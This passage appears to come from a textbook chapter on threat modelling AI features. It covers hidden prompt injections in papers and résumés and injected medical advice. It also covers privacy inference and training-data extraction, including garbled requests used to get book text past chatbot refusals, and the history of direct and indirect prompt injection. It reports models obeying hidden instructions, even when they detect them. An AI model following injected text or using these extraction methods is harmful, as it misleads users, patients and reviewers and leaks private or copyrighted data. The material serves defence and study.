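In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden such instructions in manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv, using white text or tiny fonts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 of these manuscripts. Fifteen contained short commands to praise the paper, recommend acceptance or both. The other three supplied an outline for the review, with strengths to emphasise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin's count is a minimum, because authors could have removed the text before posting their papers.

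Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin replies that a real trap would reveal AI use without helping the author. The International Conference on Machine Learning later made the same distinction. It bars authors from using prompt injection but will not penalise text that only tries to detect AI use (ICML, 2026).

Lin's examples show that authors tried the trick, but not that it got any paper accepted. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on models directly in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*. They planted flaws in a urology paper and asked three small commercial models to review it. When the text contained hidden praise, the share of reviews recommending acceptance rose from 0% to nearly 100%, and the share that found all the planted flaws fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. Asking the models for strict criticism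 did not prevent the inflated scores. In an informal test, however, Lin had found that asking for negative comments did neutralise hidden prompts.

Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tested four models on 180 medical manuscripts. After each model had made its recommendation, the researchers hid an instruction in the manuscript to make the opposite one. The models reversed 84.4% of their recommendations, and 76.8% when the prompt included a warning to disregard such instructions. DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the hidden text in 61.1% of the manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99.4%, so a model that reports an attack may still follow it.

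These averages mostly reflect hidden instructions to reject a paper, which few authors would want. The models initially accepted most of the papers, so 643 of the 720 instructions asked for rejection. For the 77 that asked for acceptance, the reversal rate was 75% without the warning and 40% with it. The warning therefore worked better against dishonest authors than the averages suggest, though it was still far from reliable.

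Results also vary by model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 machine-learning papers. They used a font that displayed harmless text, such as a copyright notice, while the underlying characters spelled out an instruction. Among papers that had first scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction lifted 71% to at least 8 with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 1.8% with GPT-5.4. Newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released two months after GPT-5.4, was about as easy to manipulate as its predecessors. The team tried only one instruction on most models, so GPT-5.4 might be vulnerable to a different one.

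Lin recommends comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text visible in an image of the page, which should expose both white text and deceptive fonts. But an author can influence a model without hiding anything. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a paper and its AI review and asked for a rewrite. AI reviewers scored the new version 0.45 points higher on average, although the science had not improved. Like a paid product review, a polished rewrite breaks no technical rule, and a search for hidden text will not find it.

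### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants use similar methods. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed about 200,000 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden injections, and the share had risen noticeably over the previous one to two years. More than 90% of the injections did not use explicit instructions, so a filter that detects only those would miss most of them.

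Other estimates are much higher. The Star (2025) reported that the staffing firm ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, or roughly 100,000 a year. Fortune (2025) reported a survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse in which 41% of US job seekers admitted to using hidden text or prompt injections. Yet The Independent cites Greenhouse's estimate that only 1% of applications contain such tricks. These figures measure different things. One person may send many applications and use the trick once, and hidden text can include the invisible keywords that applicants used before language models. The survey also relies on self-reports, while Zhang and colleagues examined documents.

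None of these counts measures how many people got an interview or a job because of hidden text. Laboratory tests can mislead in the same way if they count small effects as successes. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) counts any improvement in a candidate's assessment as a successful attack. *ResumeShield* (2026) applies a stricter criterion: the outcome of the screening must change. An employer needs the second measure, because a rise from 40 to 45 points matters little if the shortlist starts at 80. *ResumeShield* also describes a defence that keeps candidates' text out of the channel that carries instructions. This addresses hidden commands, but the employer still has to check that candidates' claimed experience is true.

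### Manipulated medical advice

The attacker usually writes the manuscript or résumé, but in medicine the person at risk may be a patient who doesn't know that someone has altered the input. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated this using 12 clinical scenarios and three small commercial models. They ran each scenario on each model three times with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations. They altered the message in which the patient asked for treatment, sometimes adding fabricated medical evidence, and checked whether the next reply recommended something unsafe.

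The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). The paper reports unsafe replies in 3.7% of the unaltered conversations, but only one such reply in another passage. Two turns later, after a question about safety, the bad recommendation persisted in 69.4% of the manipulated conversations. In a smaller test, the team tried to make larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

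The smaller test assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser could alter messages before they reached the model. Such code could probably also change the reply on the screen, so a more resistant model would not fully protect the patient. The experiment is more informative about products that add outside text to a conversation, such as a retrieved guideline.

False evidence can mislead a model without containing any instruction. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* reports 10,500 trials in which models had to tell real clinical guidelines from altered ones. They chose the altered version in 40.6% of trials. The rate was 43.8% when the alteration was an injected instruction and 61.7% when it was a deleted drug warning, which a filter for suspicious commands would not catch.

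Attackers can also use images. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* describes text and visual injections that made models miss polyps (growths that can become cancerous) in images of the bowel. All of these attacks were simulated, and Lee and colleagues note that no clinician supervised their conversations. The success rates measure what the models recommended and are weak evidence of how often a patient would come to harm.

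### The person who accepts the score

Changing a score is usually only part of an attack, because a person still has to reject the paper, shortlist the candidate or prescribe the drug. The attack therefore also depends on that person relying too much on the score, and a threat model should include their decision as a step that can fail. The tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it is called automation bias.

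Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists also became less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%.

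Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice was correct. The difference overstates how much the errors misled them, because they also lost the benefit of correct advice in those three cases.

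People may also pass on a model's output after promising not to use one. For its 2026 conference, ICML hid text in every submitted paper instructing any language model to include two phrases in its review. The organisers chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to work without AI. A person checked every case, and the conference rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. The method catches only reviewers who copy carelessly, but an author who hides instructions in a paper also relies on careless copying.

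### Which human check remains

A large Swedish trial shows that results can improve even when some human work is removed. In standard breast screening there, two radiologists read each examination. In the trial's AI group, software first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist then read most examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results for about 106,000 women in The Lancet. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

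The design kept a human reader for every woman but removed the second reader for most. That seems a good trade-off in the trial, where nobody was trying to manipulate the scores. But an attacker who falsely lowered a score would cancel the second reading and might also reassure the remaining radiologist, so the two safeguards are less independent than they look. A hospital that adopts this design therefore needs to protect its images and software more carefully than one where two people always read without a score. The trial did not test a design in which the software dismisses low-risk examinations by itself, which would remove the last human check.

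### Controls and their limits

The most useful human check relies on evidence that the attacker does not control. A lender can get a repayment record directly from a credit bureau, and a doctor can consult the original guideline. Keeping the attacker's text from a second model can also help. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that hidden instructions had only a mild effect on one automated reviewing system, possibly because a second reviewing stage never received them. But if the second stage reads only the first stage's conclusions, it may repeat the first stage's error.

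Showing a system's uncertainty can tell a reviewer when to look more closely. This works best for accidental errors, because an attacker who raises a score may also raise the confidence the system reports. Reviewers can guard against this by recording their own judgement before seeing the score, although that uses some of the time the system was meant to save.

An appeal helps people the system has wrongly refused, provided they learn of the decision and can see the reasons. It does little about manipulation that raises a score, because the applicant who benefits will not complain and whoever loses the place as a result will probably never know why.

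Random checks cover cases that nobody appeals. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample should include high-scoring and automatically approved cases, because attackers want those outcomes. Sampling can reveal that a problem exists and roughly how common it is, but it will miss most individual attackers.

Human review protects people only if the reviewer can overturn the score in practice. That takes access to the original material, enough time to read it and the authority to disagree without penalty. An organisation can test this by adding deliberately wrong scores to the queue, in a way that harms no one, and measuring how many the reviewers correct. A low rate of overturned decisions may mean either that the model is accurate or that nobody is checking.

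## From 2008: private data recovered from model outputs

On the review form, information disclosure meant that the server sent data to the browser that it should have withheld. Recommenders and trained models can disclose private data even when every access control works. They compute their output from many people's records, and someone who sees only the output can sometimes work out what one of those records contains. This is called an inference attack.

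Researchers once had some confidence that nobody could recover private data from a model's outputs. In *Privacy, Shilling, and The Value of Information in Recommender Systems*, Lam and Riedl thought that if a recommender condensed ratings into a model, recovering them from the model alone was "difficult – and perhaps impossible".

### Netflix's anonymous ratings

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommender. It removed the names and told subscribers that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger could reliably find a subscriber's records.

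The attacker starts with a few films the target has rated and the approximate dates of those ratings. A program scores every record by how well it fits, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It accepts the best match only if that record scores well above the second best. With eight ratings, two of them wrong, and dates off by up to 14 days, the method singled out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough for 68%.

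Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared a few dozen public IMdb profiles with the Netflix records and found strong matches for two of them. One person's Netflix record included opinions on political and religious films that were missing from their public profile. The sample was too small to show how many subscribers were at risk. The attack used records that Netflix had released, not a recommender's output, but it showed that knowing a few of someone's tastes can be enough to identify them.

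### Purchases inferred from public lists

*You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack that uses changes in public recommendation lists instead of the records. Suppose Dana has reviewed three obscure books under her own name. An attacker saves each book's "customers also bought" list on Monday and again on Tuesday, then looks for a title that has risen in all three lists.

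| Book Dana has reviewed | Position of an epilepsy guide on Monday | Position on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping manual | Absent | 9 |
| Welsh grammar | 10 | 6 |
| History of lighthouses | Absent | 8 |

Few people own all three books, so Dana has most likely just bought the guide. The attack relies on obscure books, because a single purchase changes their overlap with other books more. If two buyers of the grammar also own the guide, Dana's purchase raises that overlap by 50%. If a bestseller shares 2,000 buyers with the guide, her purchase raises the overlap by only 0.05%, and the list probably won't change.

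The inference can be wrong, because someone else may own the same three books. On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, many false alarms came from public libraries with thousands of titles. The attacker can improve accuracy by making fewer inferences. Over four months, the team's method made 58 inferences per LibraryThing user at 50% accuracy, or six at 90%, though the team tested it on only three very active users. On Amazon, the team could check its inferences only in the few cases where the customer later reviewed the item.

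For a larger test, the team built a recommender from the ratings of 10,000 Netflix subscribers. Among those with at least 100 public ratings, the attack recovered 4.5% of a month's activity at 90% accuracy. Even one correct inference about a medical book could do harm. The attack worked better on smaller sites, where each purchase has more effect on the lists.

Attackers earlier used fake accounts to promote products, but they can also use them to infer someone's purchase history. The attacker gives several fake accounts the same eight or so purchases that the target is known to have made. A user-user recommender then treats the fake accounts and the target as each other's nearest neighbours, so any other item it recommends to the fake accounts probably came from the target's history.

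### Membership inference, inversion and extraction

Researchers distinguish three attacks on trained models by what the attacker learns.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | The record and the model's output for it; scores help, but a ranked list can be enough |
| Model inversion | An unknown input or personal attribute that fits the model's output | Repeated queries, usually with detailed scores, and often other facts about the person |
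| Model extraction | A copy that behaves much like the original | Many queries, whose answers become training data for the copy |

Membership inference works because models tend to behave differently on records they have learned from. The record may be a user's whole history, a single purchase or a tie between two users, according to the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The survey also warns that a match between someone's history and their recommendations does not prove that the system trained on that history, because a recommender shows bestsellers to everyone.

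Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems*, dealt with this by asking the recommender twice. The first query includes the target's history and personal details, such as age and occupation. The second leaves out the history, which gives a reference list for a new user of that description. The attacker then computes:

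ρ = distance from recommendations to history ÷ distance from recommendations to reference list

If ρ is below 1, the recommendations look more like the person's history than like the generic list, and the attacker guesses that the person was in the training data. The guesses were right 75% to 93% of the time in tests on two recommenders and two MovieLens datasets, while two older methods did little better than chance.

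Such figures can make an attack seem more reliable than it is when members are rare. In the hardest of the four tests, the attack found 56% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. If 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 were members, it would flag 560 of them along with 990 non-members, so most of the people it flagged would not be members. The attacker also has to know the target's history already. Revealing membership matters most when membership is itself the secret, as with a model trained only on patients with one disease.

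Model inversion can apply to a decision-support feature. Suppose a medical score depends on age, weight and a genetic marker. Someone who knows a patient's age, weight and score can try each possible marker and keep the one that fits the score. This may work even if the patient was never in the training data, so removing the patient's record would not prevent it.

Attackers often use model extraction to prepare for another attack. In one that He and colleagues describe, the attacker trains a copy to reproduce a recommender's top items in the same order, then uses the copy's internal scores for membership inference, since the real site hides its own. Similarly, a criminal with a copy of a fraud model could test payments on it without making failed attempts that might alert the business.

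### How language models memorise

A language model has memorised a passage if training stored it in some form in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) stresses the difference because a model may hold text that no practical prompt retrieves.

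The probability that a model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. A 50-token passage has a 61% chance if each token has a 99% chance, but only about one chance in a quadrillion if each token has a 50% chance. The standard test gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it reproduces the next 50 tokens (about 37 words) exactly.

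Shorter matches are unreliable evidence of memorisation, because a good model can guess common phrases. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia entries in that data, but also 1.84% from comparable entries that were not in the data. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction.

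Extraction from language models goes back to 2021, when Carlini and colleagues recovered licences, code and personal identifiers from GPT-2. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever. Image generators also memorise training data. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues looked for pictures that appeared many times in Stable Diffusion's training data, then extracted about a hundred near copies of training pictures from the model.

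### Whole books from commercial models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reported that Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download, could reconstruct a highly memorised book from a short opening. Commercial chatbots have refusals and filters that a downloaded model may lack. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. They supplied the start of a book, asked for the exact continuation and, if the model complied, kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the team submitted randomly garbled versions of the request until each model complied. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

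| Model | Garbled requests | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The team counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so chance cannot explain these figures. As a control, the team tried the method on a novel published after the models' training, and it failed. But the table shows the best run for each model under different settings, so it is a poor way to rank them. Most runs recovered 10% or less, even though the team mostly chose books it expected models to have memorised. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

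Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can weaken its refusals. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes fine-tuning three models, including GPT-4o, and then giving them plot summaries of books not among the new examples. It reports that the outputs covered up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who also worked on the study of commercial chatbots, rejects that figure because it counts matches as short as five words, pools 100 attempts at every excerpt, and relies on summaries that may give away the book's wording. The objection seems right, given how often OLMo guessed ten tokens of text it had never seen. But Cooper accepts the longest passages, some of them hundreds of words, as genuine extraction.

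Models repeat much less training text in ordinary use than under attack. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, prompted three open models with everyday sentences and with the openings of training documents. Everyday sentences led to a complete match of 50 tokens or more in at most 0.03% of outputs, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% for the document openings. With no prompt, most models repeated about as much training text as under attack, but it was mainly licences, code and templates.

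### What each kind of feature leaks

The threat depends on the data a feature learned from. Recommenders leak behaviour, usually that of a customer the attacker already knows something about. Generators leak text and images, which may belong to an author or contain a stranger's personal details. Scoring models leak whether a particular record was in their training data. They also leak their decision rules, as when spammers used test messages to find the words that got spam past a filter.

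A shop that rents a language model has little control over what the provider trained it on. But if the shop fine-tunes the model on customers' support chats, another customer might extract those chats from the model. This differs from stealing documents through an assistant, or chats from a badly protected log, where the attacker takes text that the system has stored or just read.

### Defences and where they fall short

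Query limits slow attacks that need a lot of data, such as model extraction, but do less against an attacker with one target. The recommendation site Hunch allowed 5,000 queries a day per developer key, and Calandrino and colleagues needed only 500 to 2,500 per person. Ahmed and colleagues recovered 70% of a novel from Grok 3 with 52 requests to continue, which could look like an afternoon of normal use.

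Providers can also reveal less with each answer. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 does not supply token probabilities, while Google's for Gemini supplies the top 20. Hiding scores makes many attacks harder, but the book extractions used only text and Chi and colleagues' attack used only lists. For recommenders, Calandrino and colleagues suggest showing shorter lists, since one purchase affects the lower positions most, and updating rare items less often. With less frequent updates, the shop's recommendations would be slower to reflect an obscure book's new popularity.

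Deduplication removes repeated documents before training. It suits the licences and templates that Barmina and colleagues found, because repetition encourages memorisation. But a model can memorise a document it saw only once, and the text of a famous book remains in many quotations and slightly different editions. Deduplication doesn't help with recommenders, because each customer's history is already close to unique.

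An output filter compares a reply with protected text and blocks the reply if they match. Ahmed and colleagues got around such filters by adjusting how much text they requested at a time. Filters that look for exact copies can also miss near-verbatim ones. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that models can sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of works that nobody can extract word for word.

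Adding random noise to the output is another option. In a comment on Princeton CITP's *You Might Also Like* (2011), a blog post about the recommender study, Calandrino agreed that noise would make the attack harder but warned that someone might find a cleverer one. Differential privacy answers this with a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows or tries. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs:

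Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means that no one person's data can change the probability of any result by much. The limit is about 11% when ε is 0.1, but a factor of about 2.7 when ε is 1. Many practical systems use a looser version that allows a small probability, δ, of exceeding this limit.

Chi and colleagues tested this kind of noise on one recommender. Their attack's success rate fell from 91% to 80% at ε = 1, 78% at ε = 0.5 and 51% at ε = 0.1. A 51% success rate is about what random guessing would achieve, though they describe the attack as still effective. The 78% figure is suspiciously high. If half of the people tested were members, a real guarantee for each person at ε = 0.5 would limit any attack to about 62%, so the noise may have protected less than a person's whole history. A team that buys or builds such a system should ask exactly what its ε covers.

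Noise that hides one customer also blurs real patterns, which reduces accuracy, most of all for rare tastes. The guarantee also weakens with each release. If a shop published new lists every day at ε = 0.1, the daily values would add up to 36.5 after a year, a level that guarantees almost no privacy. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but in 2011 Calandrino and colleagues still considered a differentially private recommender with live updates an open problem. For language models, engineers add the noise during training, which makes training more expensive and the model less capable. The guarantee usually covers one document or one person, so the model may still memorise a secret that appears in many people's files.

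A shop can also keep sensitive purchases out of the recommender. The opt-out that Calandrino and colleagues found at Amazon only stopped a purchase from affecting the customer's own recommendations, and the purchase could still change the public lists. A complete opt-out would stop attackers from inferring purchases from those lists for the customers who used it, but recommendations would get worse for everyone if many did.

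## From 2016: chatbots and prompt injection

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter bot that imitated a young American and learned from the people who wrote to it. Within hours it was repeating users' racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", and a vice president of Microsoft Research apologised.

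At the time, Tay's failure seemed to be a lesson about data. *TayTweets with Trolls*, a Harvard student essay from a year later, treats Tay as evidence that even the best algorithm is useless without good material to learn from. On that reading, hostile users had poisoned Tay much as fake customers poison a recommender, so a company should control what its bot learns and block offensive output. But better training data would not have stopped users from getting Tay to repeat vile messages, because a bot can repeat text without learning from it.

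The model behind a typical chatbot today does not change during a conversation, although the application may store memories about the user. People therefore cannot retrain it by talking to it, as they did with Tay. But it follows instructions far better than Tay could, and it can follow instructions from people who have no authority to give them.

### Instructions in the user's text

By 2022 developers were building products on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could follow written instructions. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, noted that they did this by joining their own instructions to the user's text. A translation service, for instance, sent the model a fixed sentence asking for a translation, followed by whatever the user typed. Riley Goodside had just shown that a user could tell the model to ignore the request and print a phrase of the user's choosing.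 This worked even when the developer's sentence warned the model to expect it. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection".

Members of the public soon tried prompt injection on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any post that mentioned remote work. They got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten the US president. The results resembled Tay's, but users didn't have to train the bot. A single post was enough, and it affected only the bot's reply to that post.

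People suggested fixes within days, and others broke them. One fix put the user's text inside quotation marks in a structured format, but someone found an input that still got through. Another had the model check the exchange for signs of injection, but a message addressed to the checking model caused it to report that nothing was wrong. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that cross-site scripting and SQL injection had known remedies but prompt injection had none.

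### Instructions from a stranger

In these early cases, the attacker was the user, and the attacks mostly embarrassed the company that ran the bot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that chatbots had begun to read web pages and emails, so people with no access to a conversation could put instructions into it. They called this indirect prompt injection. In one test, they used the Bing chatbot in Microsoft Edge's sidebar, which could read the open page, and found that text invisible to the human reader still influenced the chatbot.

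Greshake and colleagues described several other routes. An attacker can email the text to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, hide it in an image, or encode it so that filters miss it. The attacker can also use a short instruction to make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The attacker does not have to script every step, because a model given a goal may work out how to pursue it, for example by choosing its own arguments to persuade the user.

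A test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, shows how little access an attacker needs. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe it from the side of Blue41, a company that sells security for AI systems. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sends the customer €0.02 and writes an instruction in the description of the transfer.
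2. The customer later asks the bank's assistant to show recent transactions.
3. The bank's program fetches the transactions and puts them, descriptions included, into the model's context.
4. The model follows the instruction, and its reply becomes a phishing message inside the bank's own app.

Bank transfers included descriptions long before banks had chatbots, and an odd description does little harm on a statement. The risk came from the new data flow that passed these descriptions to the model. A team that adds an assistant should therefore review every existing field that outsiders can fill in.

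### How a conversation becomes one sequence

A customer of the online shop has asked its assistant whether a blender crushes ice and now asks whether it is quiet. Before the model can answer, the shop's program assembles the following context.

| Part of the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| System prompt: answer questions about products, offer no discounts | The shop's developer |
| First question, about ice | The customer |
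| First reply | The model, partly from reviews |
| Second question, about noise | The customer |
| Five reviews that mention noise | Strangers |

The program marks each part with its role, such as system, user or assistant, and joins the parts into one sequence. When the reply is complete, the program adds it to the history. The model keeps nothing between replies, so the program sends the whole sequence again with the customer's next message.

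An instruction from a stranger's review can therefore stay in the context for many turns. If the first reply repeated a false claim from a review, the third row presents that claim in the assistant's own words, with no sign of where it came from. In long conversations, programs often replace older messages with a summary. If a model writes the summary, an injected instruction may remain in it after the original review is gone.

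Role markers in the model's input identify the developer's instructions, and a careful provider makes sure that users cannot type a genuine marker to forge a system prompt. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in describing the input as one undifferentiated sequence in which nothing marks out those instructions. Still, no part of the model checks permissions before acting on a sentence, the way the shop's server does before letting someone edit a review.

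### Who attacks whom

A threat model needs to separate jailbreaks from prompt injection because the attacks have different victims, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The table's definitions of jailbreaks and the two kinds of injection follow OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of a model released that September.

| Attack | Attacker | Who suffers | What is at stake |
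|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Anyone the harmful answer could hurt, and the model's provider | The provider's rules on dangerous content |
| Direct injection | The user | The business that runs the chatbot | The business's own instructions, such as the ban on discounts |
| Indirect injection | Someone whose text the model reads | Usually the user | The user's money, data or judgement |
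| System-prompt leakage | Usually the user | The business | The wording of its instructions and any secrets in them |

The same message can be used for a jailbreak or a direct prompt injection. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to play a character who has no rules. If the assistant then explains how to make a poison, that is a jailbreak, and if it offers 90% off a blender, that is a direct injection. The provider can test for poison recipes before release, but only the shop can test for unauthorised discounts, because the provider doesn't know that the shop doesn't give them.

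One case from Greshake and colleagues has features of both direct and indirect injection. A website adds an instruction to text that a visitor copies, and the visitor pastes the text into a chatbot without noticing the instruction. It arrives in the user's message, as in a direct injection, but a stranger wrote it and the user is the victim. The case belongs with indirect injection because, for a threat model, who wrote the instruction matters more than how it reached the chatbot.

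Reports of jailbreaks need checking. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it is reasonable to judge a jailbreak by how much harmful help it gives that people could not easily have found elsewhere.

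System prompts leak quickly. Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak* describes a file of more than 270,000 characters that a well-known jailbreaker published within hours of the model's release and presented as its system prompt. A business should assume that customers and competitors will read its own system prompt, and should keep passwords out of it. The prompt also can't enforce rules, so a limit on discounts should be set in the checkout code, where customers can't get around it by persuading the chatbot.

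### What conversation adds

An attacker can use each of a chatbot's replies to improve the next attempt, whereas a web form only accepts or rejects what someone sends. The harmful purpose may also emerge only over several messages that each look innocent, so a filter that examines each message separately will miss it.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a test in which the public was invited to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Another posed as an administrator from an ordinary email address. Others claimed that an emergency or an audit required the file, and several wrote in French, Spanish or Italian.

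The false administrator was attempting spoofing, in STRIDE terms, but there was no password to steal. In a conversation, a claim of authority is only text. The application should identify the user from the login and enforce that user's rights in ordinary code, whatever the user claims.

A filter that looks for suspicious English phrases will miss the same request in Italian, even though the model can follow it. Greshake and colleagues also imagined attackers spreading prompts in a language that the victims cannot read, with a promise that the chatbot's answer will amaze them. A filter that reads only text will likewise miss an instruction in a photograph. With voice input, software usually transcribes the speech before passing it to the model, and sounds crafted to mislead the transcription can add words to the context that nobody heard.

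### Replies that bind the business

A chatbot can also cause a loss with no attacker involved, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and claimed the reduction within a week of the first booking. The airline refused to pay.

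Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or in a chat, and that customers have no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

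The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The reasoning did not depend on the technology, which makes it more useful to a threat modeller. The ruling is still one decision by a small-claims body, and other courts need not follow it. Air Canada also weakened its case by relying on contract terms that it never put in evidence.

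Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer. A customer who tricked a chatbot into promising a free flight would probably fail that test, but one who received a false answer because a stranger had planted an instruction in a review would be in a position much closer to Moffatt's. An indirect injection may therefore make the business liable to the customer as well as embarrass it.

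Moffatt also had a screenshot. A business that keeps no record of its chatbot's answers can't challenge a forged screenshot or find the other customers who received the same wrong answer. The sum in this case was small, but a chatbot can repeat one mistake to thousands of people before anyone complains.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

When Willison named prompt injection in 2022, he compared it to SQL injection and hoped for a similar fix, in which developers would send instructions and data to the model separately. A reader told him that one version of GPT-3 already accepted the two separately and that attacks still worked. By April 2023, he considered such a fix extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were then designed.

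David C doubts that such a cure will ever exist. In December 2025 he argued that the comparison was dangerous because it can undermine developers' defences. He prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. At Bunq, the assistant had the right to address the customer as the bank. The sender of two cents did not, but got the assistant to speak for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable".

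He does find one use for the comparison. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and safer defaults spread only after a decade of breaches. He fears the pattern will repeat as companies add language models to most of their applications.

The argument is strongest on how sure a developer can be that a defence will hold. A parameterised query blocks SQL injection however clever the attacker is, whereas a defence that only makes a model less likely to obey injected instructions can still fail if the attacker is clever or persistent enough. Still, a model that gives way once in five hundred attempts is much safer in practice than one that gives way half the time, and providers have concentrated on lowering that rate.

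### What training and filters achieve

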